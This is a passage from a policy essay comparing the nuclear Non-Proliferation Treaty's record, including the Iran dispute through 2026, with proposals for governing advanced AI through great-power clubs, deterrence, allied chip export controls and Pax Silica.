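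Research on alliances supports the same conclusion. Several earlier statistical studies linked proliferation to lasting rivalries and military disputes, and a protector can ease the fears these create. But pressure from the two superpowers cannot be the whole explanation. CSIS points out that China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, and that the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Robichaud suspects that a general norm against acquiring the bomb matters more than guarantees, export controls or threats. For example, all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons there, which let each of them reassure its neighbours. However, it is very hard to separate a norm statistically from the interests of the states that profess it.

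Others look for the answer inside each country. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and concludes that leaders who stake their power on trade and foreign investment tend to renounce the bomb because pursuing it would frighten off both. Leaders of closed economies have less to lose. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), studied leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India and found that few really want a bomb. The ones who want it both fear an enemy and have great confidence in their own nation. Both books study a small number of cases, but their findings fit the many states that could build a bomb and have never tried. For such states, the treaty may have done little more than record a decision they had already made.

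### Where the treaty failed

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Israel had its bomb before the treaty opened for signature. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosive", and Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would eat grass or leaves if necessary to match India. The penalties for staying outside the treaty did not outweigh these states' fears. In 2008 the main suppliers even exempted India from their usual conditions for nuclear trade.

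Iraq and Libya joined the treaty and cheated. CSIS reports that when coalition forces uncovered Iraq's programme in 1991, Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from a test. The war over Kuwait, not inspection, stopped the programme. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 and let the IAEA verify the result. The agency also largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. Even so, CSIS notes that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is a considerable achievement, though Iraq came close enough that some of it must be luck.

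North Korea cheated on the treaty and then became the only state ever to leave it. In the 1990s IAEA inspectors discovered that it had secretly extracted plutonium, but other governments could not agree on a response strong enough to change its mind. It announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons through years of UN sanctions.

A few states have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six warheads outside the treaty, dismantled them in 1989 and joined two years later. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were left with Soviet weapons on their soil in 1991 and traded them for economic help and security assurances. The treaty made these decisions easier by offering states without the bomb a recognised status and inspectors who could verify it. But Ukraine's assurances did not protect it from Russian invasions in 2014 and 2022, which makes it harder to persuade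 other states to accept a similar trade. Ukraine gave up less than people often suppose, however, since Moscow kept control of the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons itself.

### Iran

Iran has been a party since the treaty entered into force in 1970. In 2006 the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council because it had not cooperated when inspectors looked into nuclear work it had never declared, and the council imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and the sanctions came back into force in 2025.

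On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, for the first time in 20 years. The case centred on traces of uranium inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Iran had given no technically credible account of their origin since 2019, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Israel attacked the next day. During the 12-day war, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards.

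The IAEA last put Iran's most sensitive stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons designers prefer. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of what the agency calls "significant quantities". This is consistent with a warning from Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it, although he added that this did not mean Iran had one. Since the bombing, inspectors have been unable to determine the stockpile's location or condition. Iran has let them visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but none of the bombed ones.

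A second war began in late February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes that Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) describes as massive. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that Grossi then announced that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran insisted they could come only after a final agreement. The talks had stalled by the autumn.

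On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador told the board the same day that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". On 10 September the American ambassador, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, said the resolution was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges that the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China hold vetoes and dispute the legal basis of the referral. The council did act in 2006, so the change since then is due more to relations among the great powers than to anything in the treaty.

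In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss the return of inspectors while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. It also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). *Iran's Assembly of Experts Calls for a Review of Withdrawal from the NPT* (Diao and Shadati, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, said that the assembly, a body of senior clerics, also wanted the country to rethink its defence strategy and build the "necessary" deterrent. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security committee said that members would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). In late November 2026 the leadership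 had not made that decision, so Iran was still a party to the treaty, but it was in breach of its safeguards agreement and closed to inspectors at the sites that mattered most.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The same dispute helped prevent agreement at the treaty's Review Conference, which met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. On the first day the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. Iran objected to a paragraph in the final draft which said that it "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". It also objected that the final draft left out an earlier draft's condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, did not put the text forward for adoption because there was no consensus.

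The two previous conferences failed over other regional quarrels. In 2015 the United States blocked a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. That is sensible, but following this advice might not have saved the 2026 text. Arms Control Association reported that Viet said there were difficulties with more than one section. And because the treaty provides for the inspection of nuclear plants, Iran could hardly have treated the bombing of inspected plants as a side issue.

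Viet called a third failure to agree on a final document "disastrous for this regime", but the treaty remains legally in force without one, and every party keeps the duties it had before. No state left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. The parties did lose a chance to agree on what members owe one another when one of them blocks inspectors and others bomb its plants.

### After an attack on inspected sites

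A state accepts inspections partly to reassure rivals that might otherwise attack it. The bombing of Iran weakened that reason, because its enrichment plants were attacked even though inspectors had been visiting them. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) presents the calls to leave the treaty as a crisis of confidence in safeguards. A week later, Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) quoted Iran's ambassador to the IAEA as saying that anyone who blames Iran for the loss of monitoring is reversing cause and effect. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has a strong motive to shift the blame, but other governments can follow the reasoning whether or not Iran is sincere.

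Inspections may even add to the danger. They produce a detailed record of where a country keeps its nuclear material and how its plants are laid out, and that record would help anyone planning an air raid. Iran has told the IAEA to keep such information from being "disclosed, misused or exploited". Even a state with nothing to hide might share that worry if it had a powerful enemy.

Defenders of the strikes can reply that the board had found Iran in non-compliance the day before the first attack, and that a country with a clean record, such as Japan, has little reason to expect the same treatment. On this view, force upholds the treaty when the Security Council is deadlocked and makes other states more afraid to cheat. CSIS counts Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 as enforcement of this kind. But the reactor Israel destroyed in Iraq was under safeguards, and Iraq responded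 by staying in the treaty and expanding its nuclear work in secret, although historians disagree about how much of the later programme it would have pursued anyway.

Iranian politicians have drawn different conclusions from the attacks. *Iranian Parliamentary Proposal to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), from the Egyptian news site Vetogate, describes an urgent motion by one member of parliament, who argued that membership brings Iran nothing but harm. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that senior officials had ruled out leaving. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, because merely debating withdrawal could bring further harm. If other governments reason the same way, an attack on inspected sites makes inspection less attractive and open withdrawal more dangerous. The safest course for a threatened state may then be to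 stay in the treaty but keep inspectors out. The treaty would keep its members, but everyone else would lose the information it was supposed to provide.

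## The case for a club of rival great powers

Despite these failures, the NPT appeals to people who study AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the term NPT+ for non-proliferation combined with norms of use. They describe it as the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for governing a powerful military technology, and think it may have to be the foundation for governing "transformative" AI, systems that could change whole areas of social and economic life quickly and irreversibly.

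### The three parts of NPT+

Under NPT+, a few great powers keep the technology and deny it to everyone else. They also agree on norms for using it and compensate the states that go without. The "plus" refers to the norms, since the NPT itself does not restrict when the five nuclear-weapon states may use their weapons.

For AI, the compensation could be access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. A hospital in Kenya could then have a model read its X-rays without anyone in Kenya possessing the model. This access would give the holders more control than the NPT did and be less secure for everyone else, because a model's owner can cut off a user immediately, while a country that buys a reactor has it for decades.

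Governments can start such a club without a treaty, by restricting exports on their own or coordinating informally, as the 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement do for arms and dual-use goods. A treaty adds credibility, because a state that breaks one suffers politically, and it can place duties on states outside the club. But major powers now rarely conclude treaties. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva committee where governments negotiated the NPT, has produced no major agreement for more than 25 years. They suggest that a broad regime might instead grow out of talks between two powers, as the NPT did.

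### Why great powers might agree

Emery-Xu and colleagues arrive at NPT+ partly by elimination. Scientists can shame colleagues who do dangerous work, but shame is a weak sanction when the work could make a firm rich or a country secure. National rules fail when each country fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. Limits on what the leading states may develop would cover more of the dangers, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

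Great powers give up less by joining a non-proliferation club than by accepting a cap on development or an international agency. The club protects their lead, whereas a rival might get ahead by cheating on a cap, or might capture an agency. The club also needs fewer signatories, because exporters can start refusing sales without the buyers' consent. The history of the NPT suggests that even the weaker great power gives up less in such a club. The Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States in 1967, but the treaty left it free to build more. NPT+ would likewise not limit the data centres that the United States or China could build, so China could join without giving up hope of catching up.

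The members of a small club would also need to disclose less to each other, perhaps little more than their military doctrines. Inspectors can count the shells in an arsenal without making them less useful, but a cyberweapon loses most of its value once the target knows about it, so governments with advanced AI would resist inspections of their laboratories. Monitoring goods as they cross borders is less intrusive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a ledger that follows each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre, or GPS trackers on the chips. The members would also have few suspects to consider if someone broke the rules.

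This works better for chips than for models, which are files that someone can copy and send over a network. Even with chips, a border check may not show who will use them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). To stop such use, a regulator has to know who is renting the machines, which is a step from customs work towards inspection.

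The remaining premise is that cheating achieves less when the great powers already have the technology. If they had all renounced it, one that secretly built it would be the only holder, whereas a great power that passes an existing technology to a client state adds only one more holder. Suppose, very crudely, that holders share equally in whatever power the technology brings. A second holder cuts the first one's share from 100% to 50%, while a tenth cuts each existing share from about 11% to 10%. Great powers can accept the risk that one of them will arm a client in this way, because it would not leave any of them at a decisive disadvantage.

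But that reasoning applies to the balance of power, not to theft or misuse. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance each year of losing a dangerous model to criminals. The second holder adds 0.99 percentage points to the chance of at least one theft in a given year, and the tenth adds almost as much, 0.91. The premise also assumes that no single breach is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves warn that one violation involving transformative AI might give the violator so much power that nobody could retaliate.

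### Erosion, shirking and monitoring

Emery-Xu and colleagues identify three obstacles that every non-proliferation regime faces, and the first is erosion. Excluded states lose the civilian uses of a dual-use technology and will protest unless the holders compensate them well, while firms inside the club want to sell to them. This pressure grows as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, the Western allies replaced CoCom, their strict embargo on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc, with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. A club may therefore take more effort to maintain if it succeeds in making the world feel safer.

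Powerful members may also fail to uphold the rules. They are tempted to arm their friends or overlook their violations, and they may tire of maintaining the guarantees and threats that keep other states compliant. During the Cold War, the superpowers made non-proliferation central to their foreign policy, and their spheres of influence reduced conflict between states with and without nuclear weapons. As that order decays, states such as Ukraine may want nuclear weapons of their own.

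The third obstacle is monitoring, which is probably harder for AI than for nuclear technology, though chips may be an exception. Better tracking could help with monitoring, but it would do much less about erosion and shirking, which come from the members' own interests. If a government learns from a ledger that its ally has re-exported 10,000 chips, it still has to be willing to punish the ally.

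Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible multilateral option, but say it would not be enough if its members kept taking dangerous risks to get ahead of one another. They also accept that it would divide the world into haves and have-nots. They conclude it is too soon to tell whether NPT+, verified limits on development, or an international monopoly would suit AI best.

Any great-power club for AI would have to include China, the target of American chip controls. The United States would have to decide whether to treat China as a fellow holder of the technology or as the main state to keep it from.

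### Deterrence inside the club, denial outside it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats to restrain the leading powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

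Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with what a state would fear if its rival came close to building such a system. The rival might control it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives the state a reason to sabotage the project first, which it could do with spies, covert cyberattacks on the model's training or, as a last resort, missiles against data centres. If both powers can do this and both know it, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments spell out how they would escalate and that companies build data centres away from cities.

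Threats of sabotage do little to deter terrorists, who may have no data centre to lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose denying them dangerous AI capabilities, a goal they think both the United States and China have reason to support. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, developers would guard their models against theft, and safeguards in the models would block dangerous requests. The United States would keep competing with China, for example by making more of its own chips. The plan needs less agreement than NPT+, because a state can threaten sabotage without anyone's consent.

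Some critics think the nuclear comparison is misleading. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, points out that mutual assured destruction discourages a first strike by promising retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on a willingness to strike first, which could make a crisis more dangerous. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) questions whether governments would know when to act, since they can count data centres but might miss an advance in algorithms. They might then attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

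Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that superpowers will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful work is making that temptation less likely to start a war. They also argued that governments do not need perfect intelligence, since the largest projects require huge data centres and many employees, which are hard to hide from spies.

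Their point about temptation is persuasive as a prediction, but it does not show that the result would be stable. After Israel's 1981 raid, Iraq secretly expanded its nuclear program. An AI developer that feared sabotage might also hide its work, for example by spreading its computing over many smaller sites, and its rivals would then know less than before.

Under MAIM, rivals also need to talk. If a large data centre failed suddenly during a crisis, its owners might mistake an accident for an attack. A direct line between governments would help them find out what had happened, and it is one of the few things the United States and China have agreed to set up.

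### How near the two governments have come

The presidents of the two countries, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. The plan announced at their Beijing summit in May came closest to joint denial. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would exploit it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had this kind of shared interest in mind. But by September the two governments had signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

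Bessent also said in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. His remark fits the premise that great powers accept rules that preserve their lead. It also suggests that the United States could lose interest in the talks if it lost its lead.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected to discuss both closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, also quoted a statement that China's foreign ministry made that same week, which called for "open and inclusive" development of AI and warned against "fear-mongering". A denial club would need some rule on open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but China's public position favours openness. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system of incident alerts to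 Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists two results on AI: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House.

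The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), although some analysts valued the new working groups. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also prized AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

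In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Exchanging test methods is a modest step that fits this reluctance, because a government can explain how it checks whether a model could help someone make a pathogen without revealing what its own best model can do.

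Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase is vague, and the two leaders still disagreed in public. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control.

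Bessent gave a more definite account the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This is a norm of use among the holders, which is what NPT+ adds to the NPT. Its scope is unclear, because a rule about all military decisions is much broader than one about major actions. It would also be very hard for either side to check whether an officer had made a decision or only approved what a machine recommended.

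Neither government appears to have promised to deny models or chips to third parties. No such promise appears in China's official list of the September results or in the Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, of what Bessent said about Shenzhen. The restrictions Bessent described after the summit limit what China itself can buy or rent. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, so he was treating China as a source of the problem as well as a partner in solving it.

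| Part of NPT+ | United States and Soviet Union by 1968 | United States and China by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denial to outsiders | Joint treaty text that barred transfers and new holders | No joint commitment; a plan in May to keep non-state actors from exploiting top models |
| Norms among the holders | A hotline since 1963; a promise in the treaty to negotiate on disarmament | An incident channel, a dialogue, and an understanding on humans in military decisions |
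| Benefits for those who abstain | Help with civilian nuclear energy | No joint offer |

Even at the start of that period, the superpowers had made more progress on denying the bomb to other states. By the autumn of 1965 each had proposed its own draft of a non-proliferation treaty, and by early 1967 they had agreed on the central articles. Washington and Beijing have no such drafts. Their hotline, dialogue and first norm of use put them closer to where the superpowers were in 1963, with a direct line between them but no common text on keeping the bomb from anyone else.

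Competition over technology does not by itself prevent rivals from drafting a treaty together. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT together while the United States was denying the Soviets a long list of strategic goods through CoCom. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb, and the embargo could not take it away. American chip controls, by contrast, are meant to hold China back in the same technology that the two countries would be guarding together.

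The superpowers also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from one country in particular, West Germany. The United States and China can still agree on keeping them from a third country. The September list that set up the AI dialogue also records that both presidents want Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. But they have not named a country that they both want to keep from having AI.

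## The case for a club of allies

An allied club starts with an answer to the question of whom to keep behind, which Washington and Beijing have not settled, because its target is the rival itself. Its supporters want friendly states to build the most capable AI first, deny the rival what it needs to keep up, and bargain with it later from a position of strength.

### The entente argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which called it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support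 (the "carrot"). Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off accepting the same terms and no longer competing.

The plan depends on chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that only a few firms or states can perform and can therefore deny to others. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The most important firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a denial club for chips could work with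 five friendly governments, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needs 48.

Allies also find it easier to agree. Japan has little reason to fear a Dutch lead in AI, so the two can share controls without the inspections that rivals would demand. The Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, decides by consensus and includes Russia, which can block any new control.

A club that controls the chips can also trade access to them for cooperation, and this bargain should last because chips age quickly. Belfield notes that a developer that stockpiled them would fall behind in a few years or even months. A state that wants to stay near the frontier therefore has to keep buying. A country that bought a nuclear reactor in the 1970s depended much less on the seller, as long as it could get fuel elsewhere.

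The last part of the argument is that a coalition two years ahead can stop to fix a dangerous flaw without being overtaken, while rivals who are level cannot. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted to use the lead for diplomacy as well. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting rules against proliferation.

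These uses of a lead compete, because a coalition that uses a year of its lead for safety tests has a year less to bargain with. Amodei's earlier essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), put more weight on power. It argued that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies would have the best models to themselves for a while, and might turn that into a lasting advantage because AI can help to build better AI. A country that expects its rival to seek such an advantage has little reason to believe that the rival will use its lead to be cautious. Amodei also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and gains from any policy that holds them back, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

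American officials have used similar language under both parties. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In its *AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration added an incentive by proposing to export the whole range of American AI technology, from chips to applications, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

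### The chip controls of October 2022

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, on 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse. The rule had two tests, and a chip needed a licence if it met both. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, could do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

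$624 \times 8 = 4{,}992$

The A100 also exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it didn't need one. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test and added one based on performance relative to the chip's area, which brought the A800 under the export controls.

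A ban on American sales alone would have sent Chinese buyers to other countries. The Commerce Department therefore claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology or software. That covered nearly every advanced chip, including those that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for designers around the world.

The other half of the controls was meant to stop China from making such chips itself. American companies needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese plants that made advanced processors or memory. For processors, the threshold was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation of manufacturing. Smaller numbers refer to newer generations. American citizens and residents also needed permission to help these plants, and some had to leave their jobs in China.

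The United States could not act alone so easily on chip-making equipment. American firms lead in several kinds, but the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron compete with them in other steps. The three governments reached an understanding in early 2023. In July Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment, and in September the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. The Dutch had already kept extreme ultraviolet machines from China since 2019 by withholding a licence. Neither government named China in its rules, and each kept the power to decide on its own exports.

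The allies accepted limits on a profitable trade within a year, whereas the nuclear suppliers in London needed about two years of meetings to agree on their first guidelines. For most of that year, though, Dutch and Japanese companies could sell China some kinds of equipment that their American competitors could not. Belfield calls the result the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, though how far it has held China back is a separate question.

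### A licence exception for states with matching rules

With its next measure, the United States rewarded allies for matching its controls. On 6 September 2024 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide licence requirements on some quantum computers, some chip-making equipment, the technology for a new kind of transistor, and machines for printing metal parts. The quantum computers covered were those with at least 34 working qubits, the units in which they store information, and low enough error rates.

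The department also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls. It let American companies send a listed item without a licence to any country that the department had found to have equivalent controls on it. Britain, for example, had introduced its own controls on quantum computers earlier that year, so a company in Colorado could ship a controlled quantum computer to a British laboratory without a licence but would need one to ship it to Brazil.

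This required no new treaty, and Russia could not veto it as it could in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A government qualified by changing its own law to bar sales to the same buyers that American law did. This is about as close as export law comes to Buchanan's voluntary club, since members give up some sales in exchange for easier trade with the United States. But the United States alone decided whether a country's controls were good enough for membership.

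### Three tiers of countries

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend this kind of sorting to the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, announced on 13 January 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country. It would also have required one for the weights, or trained parameters, of the most capable models, those trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. Open-weight models were exempt. The exceptions to the licence requirement divided the world into three tiers.

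| | Japan (first tier) | India (second tier) | China (third tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier as a whole | The United States and 18 close allies | Most other countries | Arms-embargoed states, among them Russia and Iran |
| Advanced chips | No licence or ceiling for companies based there | A national ceiling of about 50,000 chips up to 2027, with exceptions | Licence, normally refused |
| Weights of the most capable closed models | Free to receive | Mostly under licence, with security conditions | Licence, normally refused |

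The Commerce Department set the ceiling for second-tier countries in units of computing performance, 790 million of them. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, counts for about 15,800, which gives roughly 50,000 chips:

$790{,}000{,}000 / 15{,}800 = 50{,}000$

India had several ways to get more chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips would not count towards the ceiling. The ceiling would double if the Indian government made an agreement with the United States and aligned its export controls and security standards with American ones. A single Indian company that met American security standards could apply to buy up to about 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times the basic ceiling for the whole country. American cloud companies could also build data centres in India, but none could put more than 7% of its AI computing in any one second-tier country.

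This expressed the incentive in numbers, and it put pressure on countries that had never been adversaries. Poland, a NATO member that hosted American troops, was in the same tier as India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The framework also split the European Union's single market, with ten of the 27 member states in the first tier and the other 17 in the second.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies would have had to comply. The Commerce Department said the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The controls on China stayed in place. The administration preferred to make deals with the countries in between one at a time, and it announced large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates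 that same week.

The withdrawal exposed a difficulty in trading access for alignment. The offer works best when its terms are clear, because a government then knows what it has to do to get more chips. But with a clear ranking, most of the world's governments can see that the United States trusts them less than it trusts its closest allies, and they can also see how their neighbours ranked. Deals with individual governments avoid that insult, but make it harder for outsiders to know what they must do to join.

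### Pax Silica

The administration's own club, Pax Silica, took a softer form. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, and representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain founded it by signing a declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders, and lists Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD as guests. The initiative covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models.

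The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to little. They "encourage" joint projects, "seek" ways to make supply chains more secure, and "intend" to strengthen economic and national security cooperation. They recognise the importance of working together to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration lists no forbidden exports and sets no penalties. It does not name China, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

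India joined Pax Silica at a ceremony in New Delhi in early 2026. Ten more countries signed at a second summit in Washington in June, and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan among the newcomers. It also relays a report that the Commission regards the declaration as a political statement with no legal force, and that French critics saw an attempt to "colonize Europe".

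According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group then had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Critics call it unfocused and inconsistent, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but Bean considers it the best placed of such groupings. Unlike the coalition of democracies that Amodei described, it includes Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies but have minerals, energy or money. A club that chooses members for what they contribute to the supply chain will grow faster than one that chooses them for their form of government, but it cannot easily claim to defend democracy.

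The group also shows little interest in using a lead to go slower. At the June summit, 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg had already said, "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", as quoted in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Members that take such pledges seriously would use little of any lead they gained to proceed more cautiously.

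### The San Francisco Declaration

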